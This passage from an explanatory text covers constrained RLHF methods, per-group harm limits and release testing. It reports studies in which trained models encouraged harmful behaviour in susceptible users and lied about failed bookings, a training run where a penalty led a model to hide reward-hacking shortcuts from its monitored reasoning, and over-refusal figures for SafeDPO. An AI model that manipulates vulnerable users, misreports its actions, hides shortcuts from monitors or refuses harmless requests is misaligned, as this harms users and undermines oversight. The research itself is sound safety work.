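With λ = 1 in the example, each extra percentage point of A raises the objective by 0.003 up to the limit. Beyond the limit, each point still adds 0.003 in reward but brings a penalty of 0.007, so the objective peaks where A's share is 1/7, the same mix as before. This holds for any fixed λ above 3/7, and the solution is a single policy instead of an average over rounds.

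A weighted sum with λ = 1 always gives B, because it penalizes all harm, even harm within the limit. With λ = 10, it always gives C, but penalizing only the excess still gives the mix of A and B. In theory, any fixed weight on the excess works if it is large enough.

The developer has to average the harm scores before comparing them with the limit. If the developer instead penalizes each reply for its own excess, A is penalized for an excess of 0.6 and B gets no penalty, so at λ = 1 the policy always gives B. This rule is stricter because one reply's low harm score can no longer make up for another's high score.

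### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues introduced constrained training to RLHF in 2023. They wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less, the safe side of their cost model's scale, but they couldn't enforce that with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

The team started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it in three rounds. In each round, annotators judged three to six replies per prompt, and the team fitted new reward and cost models, then trained the policy. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest version with prompts and added the ones that worked to the prompt set.

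The multiplier followed a slightly different update from the one above:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\bar c_k - d\big),$$

where $\bar c_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is the step size. The logarithm keeps the multiplier positive. In the second and third rounds, the limit was −3 and α was 0.04. If the multiplier was 1 and the average cost was −1, two points over the limit, the next multiplier would be 1.08. Dai and colleagues also divided the combined signal by $1+\lambda$, so a high multiplier shifted the balance towards safety without overwhelming the KL penalty.

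The limit is set well below zero because an average of zero could still leave about half the replies on the unsafe side. Even an average of −3 does not rule out serious harm. If 90% of replies had a cost of −4 and the other 10% had a cost of 6, the average would be −3. Because the scale has no lower bound, very safe replies can offset very harmful ones in the average.

On the paper's own test prompts, most of which concerned safety, annotators found 53.08% of Alpaca's replies harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Judging by their ratings, people would prefer the final model's replies to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. In the third round, when the policy was already within the limit, most of the improvement was in helpfulness, as one would expect from a falling multiplier.

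The team also compared the first round of training with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the replies from constrained training to be better on both qualities.

This result is a little surprising because, with a KL penalty, the best policy under a limit is also the best policy for some fixed weight, so a fine enough search should find it. The seven weights tested may have been too widely spaced, or changing the multiplier during training may have led to a better policy. The experiment is good evidence that the method avoids a search over weights, but weaker evidence that it reaches a balance no fixed weight can.

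In another comparison, annotators gave a single overall preference, and the team trained an ordinary RLHF policy on these preferences. Helpfulness improved clearly, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate scores and a limit on harm.

Dai and colleagues studied only single exchanges and left longer conversations to future work, so their results provide little evidence about harm that builds up over many turns, such as growing emotional dependence.

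### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit and colleagues replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the excess. Suppose that the reward of every reply lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the limit and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises the penalised objective. Their theorem says that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$,

$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon} \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] \;\text{ and }\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[c] \le d+\varepsilon.$$

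The second part holds because if $\hat\pi$ exceeded the limit by more than $\varepsilon$, its penalty would be larger than $R_{\max}$, too large for any reward to offset. Its total would be below zero, and $\pi^*$, which has no penalty, would do better.

The last step works only if the expected reward of $\pi^*$ isn't negative, and the theorem doesn't include this assumption. Reward models trained on comparisons often give negative scores, because their zero point is arbitrary. Doubling the required weight to $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ fixes the proof.

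A more practical difficulty is that the theorem describes the exact maximiser, which training may not find. In theory, raising the weight above the required value does no harm. But when Pandit and colleagues fixed it at 30, all the policy's replies stayed within the safe region of their cost model, and many became much less helpful. This is possibly because training estimates the expected cost from small batches, so a large weight produces a large penalty whenever a batch happens to exceed the limit. Pandit and colleagues recommend choosing a moderate weight by experiment, which brings back some of the tuning the method was meant to avoid.

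People compared the resulting model with Dai and colleagues' on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks. With ties counted as half a win, the newer model won 54% of the comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the cost model used in training classified 106 of the newer model's replies as safe, compared with 22 of the older model's. The human comparisons are better evidence, because that cost model had also supplied the training penalty. But the new cost model may explain more of the difference in those comparisons than the fixed penalty does.

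### Testing the limit before release

Both methods rely on an average measured during training, which may be too optimistic because the policy has trained on those prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore hold back some prompts for a final test. If the model fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might keep the previous version.

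The test uses an upper estimate of the expected cost:

$$U = \bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le d,$$

where $\bar c$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the cost on $m$ held-out prompts, and $t$ depends on the level of confidence. For 95% confidence and a large sample, it is about 1.65.

Suppose a policy gives A one time in eight and B otherwise, and the held-out costs match those proportions. The average cost is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.23. With 400 prompts the upper estimate is 0.207, so the policy fails a limit of 0.2 even though its true cost is lower. With 2,000 prompts the estimate is 0.196 and it passes. The original mix, with A one time in seven, has a true cost exactly at the limit and would fail about 95% of the time however many prompts the developer used. This is why Chittepu and colleagues train against a pessimistic version of the limit, which adds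 a margin for uncertainty.

They prove that the chance of returning a model whose true expected cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples, and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The second assumption is more doubtful because people can rephrase a harmful request until it works.

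In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta$ set to 10%, none of the returned models was over the limit. This is encouraging, but it would happen about 4% of the time even if the true failure rate were 10%. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a model that was over the limit. In a separate comparison with one run at each of five limits, this method met all five and Safe RLHF met only the three loosest.

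Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the labels that set the zero point in Dai and colleagues' version. An average cost below zero therefore has no clear meaning in terms of harm. The statistical guarantee still holds, but developers would need to calibrate the scale with labelled examples to choose a sensible limit.

### SafeDPO and other methods without reinforcement learning

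*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the stricter goal of giving every unsafe reply a probability of zero, by treating its reward as minus infinity. With the usual KL penalty, the best policy then keeps only the safe replies and favours those with higher rewards. In the medication example, if a cost above 0.2 counts as unsafe, the policy with β = 0.1 never gives A and gives B 99.6% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.60, so ruling out A lowers the expected reward by only 0.04 compared with the limit on the average.

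SafeDPO needs no reward model, cost model or multiplier. It edits a set of preference pairs using a label that marks each reply safe or unsafe, then trains on them with DPO:

- If the preferred reply is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred reply is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both replies are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

So a user who prefers A to B produces a pair that teaches the policy to prefer B. Kim and colleagues also add an optional margin that pushes safe and unsafe replies further apart during training. They prove that this procedure has the same solution as the strict problem, as long as the starting model has some minimum chance of giving a safe reply to each prompt.

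They tested the method on about 27,000 training pairs from Dai and colleagues' project. Five annotators rated replies to 100 questions, and a separate test on XSTest measured refusals of harmless prompts and safe replies to harmful ones.

| Training | Safety, human rating | Helpfulness, human rating | Needless refusals | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.430 | 0.868 | – | – |
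| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| DPO, keeping only pairs with a safe winner | – | – | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing the pairs in which an unsafe reply won, instead of swapping them, did little for safety (third row) because it left too few examples of unsafe replies losing. SafeDPO was the safest method on XSTest but refused about four times as many harmless requests as Safe RLHF. Wachi and colleagues' SACPO, which uses separate training steps for helpfulness and safety, was closer to Safe RLHF, with 86% safe replies and 2.4% needless refusals.

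The theorem assigns unsafe replies zero probability, yet human annotators gave SafeDPO a safety score of 0.943. The proof doesn't cover how well a model trained on a finite set of pairs generalises to new questions.

Dai and colleagues found that Safe RLHF raised helpfulness along with safety, but in the human ratings here, helpfulness was much lower with Safe RLHF than with supervised training alone. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how helpfulness is defined. If annotators count a well-explained refusal as helpful, a safer model can score higher on both measures, but under a stricter definition the same refusal lowers its helpfulness score.

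### Applying the limit when the model answers

Developers can also leave the model's weights unchanged and enforce the limit when the model writes a reply. The simplest method, best-of-N sampling, has the model write several candidates and sends the one with the highest score. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use $r - \lambda c$ as the score and find λ from a small set of sample prompts.

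With a KL penalty, the best policy's expected cost never rises as λ increases, so the developer can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the range. In the earlier table, λ = 0.5 gave a cost of 0.45 and λ = 1 gave 0.12, so the right value for a limit of 0.2 lies between them. The midpoint, λ = 0.75, gives a cost of 0.203, and a few more steps lead to λ = 0.755. The search takes little computing because the stored candidates and their scores don't change.

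Best-of-N only approximates the policy in that calculation. With λ = 0.75, B beats A, but A still wins if none of the candidates is B. The expected cost is 0.27 if the starting model writes four candidates, which is over the limit, and 0.12 if it writes ten. A developer should therefore recheck the expected cost against the limit, using the number of candidates the product will generate. Methods that steer the model word by word are even less exact, and Chittepu and colleagues offer their multiplier only as a heuristic for them.

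In tests on Llama 3.2 3B, the search gave a λ of 0.6. Lower values broke the harm limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The method did about as well as SafeDPO, but Safe RLHF achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Changing λ made little difference to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the replies. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models, so both ratings apparently measured general quality. This is a reason for caution about other results in this field that use a language model to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness.

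Limits at this stage can also apply to each reply. Pandit and colleagues score each candidate by its reward minus a penalty for any cost above the limit. If rewards are non-negative and the penalty's weight is large enough, the highest-scoring candidate exceeds the limit by at most a small tolerance, provided at least one candidate is within the limit. If the starting model in the example writes ten candidates, the chance that all of them are A is about one in a thousand, and the developer needs a fallback for that case. They report that with ten candidates, more than 90% of replies were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

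*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) goes further by tracking how much of the harm limit remains as the model writes a reply. If the limit is 0.2 and the first sentence has used 0.15, the rest of the reply may use only 0.05. A separate model estimates which continuations are likely to stay within the limit. The method aims to meet the limit with probability one, rather than only on average.

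### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees apply to the cost a model predicts, or to the labels in a dataset, not to harm itself. Suppose the cost model gives reply A a cost of 0.3 instead of its real cost of 0.8, because the reply is warm and contains no alarming words. A policy that gives A half the time can then satisfy the limit with a predicted cost of exactly 0.2, although its real cost is 0.45, slightly more than before training. A held-out test using the same cost model would not detect the error.

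Most of the guarantees also apply only to the average cost. A limit of 0.2 allows a policy whose replies all have a cost of 0.2, but also one where a fifth of replies have a cost of 1 and the rest have none. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead compares the whole distribution of costs with the starting model's, and requires that the trained policy be no more likely than the starting model to exceed any given cost. This protects against rare, severe failures, but it can also preserve the starting model's flaws. In the medication example, the starting model refuses 20% of the time, at zero cost. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid a policy that always gives B, because its replies would have a cost above zero more often than the starting model's.

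Pandit and colleagues don't enforce the limit on every reply in training, because that would mean optimising against the single worst reply the model could write, which makes training brittle.

### When the reward comes from users

The main experiments on Safe RLHF and its successors based the reward on annotators' judgements of helpfulness rather than on product users' reactions. The mathematics is the same for user feedback, but some practical consequences differ.

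One advantage of the limit is that it still works when the scale of the user rewards changes. Suppose a new signal doubles every user reward in the medication example. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the highest-scoring reply changes from B to A. Under the limit, the multiplier rises from 0.43 to 0.86 and the mix of replies stays the same. This would have been useful in a case like the GPT-4o update, where new signals weakened the existing ones, but only if the limit had covered sycophancy.

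However, the step size does not adjust automatically to the scale of the rewards. If the user rewards come from hearts corrected to their true probabilities, they are 0.075 for A, 0.013 for B and 0.001 for C. The best mix under the limit is still one A to six Bs, with a multiplier of about 0.088. But with the earlier step of 0.5, a single round of A raises the multiplier by 0.3, far above the level at which refusing scores best. The policy ends up repeating one round of A and three rounds of C. Its average cost is exactly the required 0.2, but it almost never gives B, the reply a careful doctor would want. Putting the rewards on a common scale before training, or using a much smaller step, avoids this.

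A limit on harm also doesn't prevent reward hacking that the cost model scores as harmless. The Meta AI policy that earned hearts by saying "bye" would have satisfied any such limit, so the developer still needs the KL penalty and separate quality checks.

Frequent updates, such as Cursor's, weaken the statistical guarantees. If each release has a 5% chance of breaking the limit undetected, a hundred releases would include five such failures on average. Users also change their prompts as they learn what the new version will do, so each test needs recent conversations.

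The most important difference is that, with user feedback, the policy uses its allowance for harm wherever people reward harm most. Suppose conversations about medication and about whether a partner is a narcissist are equally common, and the limit of 0.2 covers both together. Telling the user that the partner is a narcissist gains 0.4 in reward over the careful answer and adds 0.6 in cost, or 0.67 of reward per unit of cost. Giving A instead of B in the medication conversations gains only 0.43 per unit. The best policy therefore always gives B to the users who stopped their medication, and tells half of those who ask about a partner that the partner is a narcissist.

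## Checking that the constraint works for every group of users

A limit on the average harm score allows all the harm to fall on a few people. Suppose 2% of users always get a harmful reply, which scores 1, and the rest always get a harmless one, which scores 0. The average is 0.02, so the policy meets a limit of 0.05.

### A separate limit for each group

The remedy is to apply the limit to each group $g$ separately:

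$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y) \mid g\big] \le d \quad \text{for every group } g.$$

The affected users have an average cost of 1, twenty times the limit of 0.05, so the policy now fails. A single overall limit would have to be 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 to protect them equally well, and it would then restrict everybody else too. In the medication example, even the careful reply B has a cost of 0.1, so a policy limited to an average of 0.001 could give B only 1% of the time and would have to refuse otherwise.

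During training, each group needs its own multiplier, but the estimated rate of harmful replies is noisy for small groups. In a batch of 500 replies, only about ten go to a group that makes up 2% of users. One harmful reply puts that group's estimated rate at 0.1, twice the limit, and if none are harmful the estimate is zero. Developers can reduce this noise by averaging over many batches or including extra conversations from small groups.

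Developers can only set limits for groups they can identify. A product may record a user's language and country, but users don't report being easily influenced. Even without such labels, developers can check whether the same people keep being harmed. One way is to split each user's conversations into two halves, find the 2% of users with the highest rate of harm in the first half, and measure their rate in the second. If the policy always harms the same 2%, their rate stays at 100%. If it harms everyone 2% of the time at random, their rate falls to about 2%, because their high rate in the first half was due to chance.

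### How many conversations a test needs

If a group gets harmful replies at a true rate of $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$. That chance is 5% when $np = \ln 20$, which is about 3. So if a test of $n$ conversations finds no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that

$$p < \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Rate to rule out | Conversations needed from the group, with no failures | Ordinary conversations to search, if the group is 2% of traffic |
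|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 150,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a 5% rate takes about 95 conversations instead of 60. Developers have to decide in advance how many conversations to run and how many failures to allow, because a test that continues until the result looks good will pass too many bad models. The conversations should also come from different people, since repeated chats with one user provide much less information than the same number of chats with different users.

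If a release requires every group to pass, the individual tests don't need to be stricter, because a model that breaks the limit for even one group still has at most a 5% chance of passing. But good models can fail too. A model with a true failure rate of 1% in each of 20 groups passes a 60-conversation test 55% of the time, but almost never passes all 20. With 300 conversations per group and up to eight failures allowed, the test still rules out a 5% failure rate, and the same model passes all 20 about 93% of the time. Grading those 6,000 conversations is cheap with an automatic grader but expensive with human reviewers.

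### An experiment in which 2% of users were susceptible

The main evidence that training can lead a model to single out a small group of users comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with ordinary safety training, on the reactions of simulated users in four settings.

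| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Has a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Is wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks and encourage it |
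| Political questions | Asks about a disputed subject and hints at an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Another language model, playing the user, rated each conversation from 1 to 10. In each round, the team sampled 160 conversations, treated the ten highest-rated as thumbs up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs down, and updated the model with KTO, the method for unpaired labels. They used the updated model in the next round and continued until the ratings stopped rising. They then examined the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably release that one.

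At first, all the simulated users were susceptible, meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved well outside action advice. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to do it unnoticed.

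Not everyone wants this kind of encouragement, so in therapy talk the team made only some of the users susceptible. The others gave higher ratings to sound advice. The model saw a short profile of each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice.

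The team's selection of examples may help explain why such a small group had so much influence. Out of 160 conversations, about three involve susceptible users. If those three get the highest ratings, they make up three of the ten positive examples, so 2% of users account for 30% of the approval the model learns from. A live product could have the same problem if people who receive flattering or permissive replies are especially likely to give feedback.

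The model could single out susceptible users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half the users were susceptible and the team varied the clues that distinguished them. In one version, the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to treat them differently even faster than before. In another, both groups had identical profiles and opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. A developer who had set separate limits by age, country and language would have missed this behavior in both versions.

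### What safety data and standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues added safety examples from two public datasets of human comparisons to each round of training. The examples had little effect on harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using an AI judge to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler harm in others.

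They then gave the trained models standard tests. The first consisted of 1,070 quiz questions, with and without a hint at the answer the user believed. In the second, the models gave feedback on 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, sometimes after being told that the user liked or disliked the piece. The third measured toxic language in the models' completions of 400 unfinished sentences. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained with only susceptible users. The model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not remove the harm, so a developer who relied on these tests would have wrongly concluded that the safety data had worked.

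The harmful behaviour carried over to problems the models had not trained on, and sometimes to different settings. For example, a model trained on action advice also lied about bookings. The tests missed this behaviour because they didn't include the kinds of situation in which the models misbehaved. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among those it used to decide whether to release GPT-4o, but adding a standard one might not have been enough.

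Asking a model about its principles is no better a test. When asked, one model trained with 10% susceptible users said that recommending drug use was never excusable. Yet it told a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days to take a small amount to get through the week. His profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot. When the researchers instead described him as willing to examine his addiction, and changed nothing else in his profile or message, the model advised him not to relapse. When they had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

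The experiment shows that this kind of targeting can happen, but not how often it would happen in a real product. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and no real users took part. The booking tool always failed, and in action advice the harmful choice always led to a good experience, which they admit is unrealistic. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are still small by current standards. The researchers tested the 2% case only in therapy talk. They also didn't subtract a cost from the reward or set a limit on that cost, so the results don't show how well either method would have worked.

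They do offer one reason to think the problem also occurs outside simulations. The best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai. The behaviour in those conversations resembles what they saw in their simulated training, but a handful of cases can't establish that training on user feedback caused it.

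### Later experiments with other models and rewards

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), a follow-up study, found that the harm depends heavily on the setting. It adapted every setting except booking assistance and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and the study measured how much more harmful the replies to them were than the replies to everyone else. This gap shrank with model size in therapy talk (rank correlation −0.84) but grew with model size in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

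To find out why, the researchers changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to stop larger models from doing worse. Larger models started to do better only when the researchers also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. Larger models seem to respond more carefully to an explicit warning, but they also seem better at detecting and exploiting a user's desire for approval. Ordinary chats contain many hints of that desire and few explicit warnings.

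The results from therapy talk partly contradict the earlier study, because larger models could earn high ratings without encouraging harm, for instance by asking the simulated users questions. The training method probably matters here. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt and so mostly reinforces replies that the model already writes fairly often. By contrast, picking the best ten conversations out of 160 can bring a rare harmful reply into the training data. Safety training makes such replies rarer, and two models without it were about as exploitative in therapy talk as the smallest chat models.

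That protection can fail late in training. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no gap in therapy talk for the first half of training, then developed a larger gap than the two smallest models in its family. Neither the models' replies before training nor their scores on most of seven safety benchmarks reliably predicted which models would become harmful. A sycophancy benchmark predicted this well in action advice but not in therapy talk, although both settings involve people asking about harmful behaviour.

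A developer needs to measure the absolute level of harm as well as the gap between groups, because a model that harms everybody equally has no gap. The absolute levels in this study are uncertain. The three researchers rated 150 replies themselves, and their AI grader ranked the replies in much the same order, but its harm ratings for the therapy and advice replies were lower on average than theirs.

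*TherapyGym* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It trained a therapy chatbot on conversations with simulated patients and rewarded it for clinical skill and safety, not for patients' approval. By human ratings, the chatbot's skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 and its safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. So training on an explicit safety score can reduce harm in this kind of conversation. Reducing harm is harder when the safety score has to compete with the approval of users who want to be told that one more drink is fine.

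### When a penalty changes only what is visible

A policy can reduce its penalty by producing fewer harmful replies or by producing harmful replies that the cost model misses. Suppose 10% of replies are harmful and the cost model catches 90% of them, so the measured rate is 9%. After training, 8% of replies are harmful but the cost model catches only a quarter of them, so the measured rate is 2%. The measured rate has fallen by 78%, although the actual rate has fallen by only 20%.

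Google came across a similar problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, also reached the reasoning the model writes before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small, and no released model came from it.

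During training, features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Over the same period, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so a developer who monitored the reasoning for those words would have reported a large improvement.

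In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model's references to shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model less open about shortcuts, but not that it caused the rise in shortcuts. The run also concerned shortcuts rather than ethics. Still, any penalty that depends on what a scorer can see could change what is visible more than what the model does. The tests that improved after safety training in Williams and colleagues' experiment may be another example.

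Developers should therefore keep some of their evidence out of training. If they want to use a model's reasoning to detect problems, they should not reward or penalise the content of that reasoning. They also need a second ethical scorer that the policy has never trained against, and people to read replies that both scorers have passed. In the invented example, about 6% of the replies that the cost model passes are harmful. A random sample of 300 passed replies would contain about 18 harmful ones, whereas reviewing only flagged replies would find none of these.

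### A checklist before release

These checks are for a trained model that has already met its limit on average cost.

- Test the model on conversations like those it trained on, including any user profile or memory it can see. Williams and colleagues warn that other prompts may lack the cues that trigger harmful behaviour. Run some messages twice with different profiles. If someone described as anxious for approval is told to stay off their medication and someone described as independent is told to call a doctor, the model has failed.
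- Report the results for each group and each topic, with the number of conversations behind every figure. Twenty groups and ten topics make 200 combinations, so even 60 conversations for each would require 12,000. A developer who can't afford that should start with the combinations where users have most to lose, or where they reward harmful replies most.
- Look for rare tactics as well as common ones. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation over several turns, recommends giving priority to infrequent tactics that greatly weaken a user's resistance. A test that only counts harmful replies would give these the same weight as mild flattery.
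- Run whole conversations and judge them as a whole. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, 18% of 20-turn conversations will contain at least one harmful reply. Some harm, such as growing dependence, may not be visible in any single reply.
- Check again after time has passed. Ask a random sample of users a week and a month later what they did with the advice and whether they regret it, and include people who have stopped using the product. Repeat the tests on recent conversations.
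- Have people review a random sample that includes replies the automatic scorers passed. They should not know which version wrote each reply. For subjects such as medication and addiction, some of the reviewers should have relevant professional experience. Compare their ratings with the AI grader's separately for each topic.
- Decide what will block the release before seeing any results. Reasonable conditions include an upper estimate above the limit for any group, a wider gap between groups than in the previous version, or a single confirmed case of severe harm, such as encouraging suicide. A fall in measured cost that human reviewers can't confirm should also block it. High user ratings should not override any of these conditions.

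## Deciding between this approach and RLHF

Ordinary RLHF may be safer when a developer has to guard against flattered and susceptible users, because annotators work under guidelines and gain little from being told they are right. RLHF usually includes ethical criteria too, so a fair comparison has to start with how the two approaches differ.

### Who judges, and whether ethics has its own score

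InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, had no separate ethical score. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to consider what the user wanted, whether the response was truthful, and whether its language was biased or toxic. These aims conflicted when a user asked for something potentially harmful. In those cases, the researchers prioritized helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

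In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's assistant on two sets of comparisons. Workers picked the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations, and the more harmful one in conversations where they tried to provoke bad behaviour. The first batch had 44,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 42,000 about harm. Later batches added 74,000 about helpfulness and 2,000 about harm, so harm's share of the total fell from 49% to 27%. Changing the mixture changes how much a reward model learns about harm, much as changing a weight in the objective would, although this objective has no such weight.

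The two approaches differ in who judges the replies and in whether ethics has its own term in the training objective, and a developer can change either one alone. Safe RLHF kept the annotators but scored harm separately, and it reduced harm much more than training on a single overall preference did. Developers therefore don't need user feedback to make ethics explicit, so the case for user feedback depends on users judging something better than annotators do.

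The value of a separate term is easiest to see in symbols. Suppose an annotator who gives one overall verdict values a reply at

$$h(x,y) - \kappa\,c(x,y),$$

where $h$ is helpfulness, $c$ is harm, and $\kappa$ is the rate at which this annotator trades one for the other. The formula has the same shape as a reward minus a weighted cost, but $\kappa$ is buried in the labels. In the medication example, if we treat the user rewards as helpfulness, an annotator prefers the warm reply B to the cheerful reply A only if $\kappa$ is above 0.43. If the annotators used 0.3 and the developer later wants 1, their verdict on this pair is wrong, along with an unknown number of others. They have to judge again. A developer with separate scores changes one number.

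### The comparison point by point

The table compares RLHF in its simplest form, with one overall judgement per pair, and user feedback combined with a separate ethical score.

| | RLHF with annotators | User feedback with an ethical score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a judgement | About a dollar, sometimes over ten | Free from users, but the ethical score costs extra |
| Volume | Limited by budget | Limited by traffic |
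| Judges | Dozens to hundreds of selected people | Many users, self-selected |
| What they know | The guidelines, but not always what the user meant | Their own purpose, but not what the reply left out |
| When they judge | Soon after reading | Seconds to weeks later |
| Can the model tell who is judging? | Usually not | Often, because the judge is in the conversation |
| Where the trade-off is | In guidelines and the data mixture | In a weight or limit |
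| Changing a rule | New comparisons | New ethical scores, with the user data unchanged |

The saving in the last row depends on who applies the rules, and most of it disappears if human annotators supply the ethical score. By Lambert's estimates, having people judge 100,000 comparisons again would cost about $100,000, while using an AI grader would cost less than $1,000.

A small group of annotators can also produce a lot of data. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine replies at a time, and each ranking contains between 6 and 36 pairs. The 33,000 prompts behind its reward model would give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as if they were independent.

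Few people produced these labels. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, after testing whether they could spot harmful replies and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports that roughly half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), surveyed 21 of its annotators and found them more likely to be white and American. At Anthropic, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data at one stage. These pools were not random, and even a random pool of 40 people has a 45% chance of containing no one from a group that makes up 2% of users.

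Selecting and training annotators doesn't produce consensus. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time, and a second group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77% of the time. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

### What users know that annotators don't

Annotators usually judge replies to requests that other people wrote. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may have misread what users wanted, and they told them to skip requests whose purpose was very unclear. This avoids guesswork but leaves out people who struggle to explain what they need. Even an annotator who understands a request may not share the user's priorities, which is why Han and colleagues used the heart reactions that users gave to replies.

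Users also learn things by acting on a reply. Bai, Jones and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. They had told the workers that "lying isn't helpful", but had not expected them to check many facts. A user who clicks on the link finds out in seconds. Users have the same advantage with code that crashes or a recipe that fails, but largely lose it with advice about a quarrel.

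Laboratories can narrow this gap by telling annotators more about the user. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise several replies. They sometimes also see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which may include where the user lives.

The extra context reduces users' privacy somewhat. OpenAI hides usernames and uses a model to remove personal details, but it acknowledges that some get through. A few of the prompts asked ChatGPT not to share the conversation. People may therefore still read users' chats when a developer uses annotators instead of user feedback.

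### Why it matters whether the model can identify its judge

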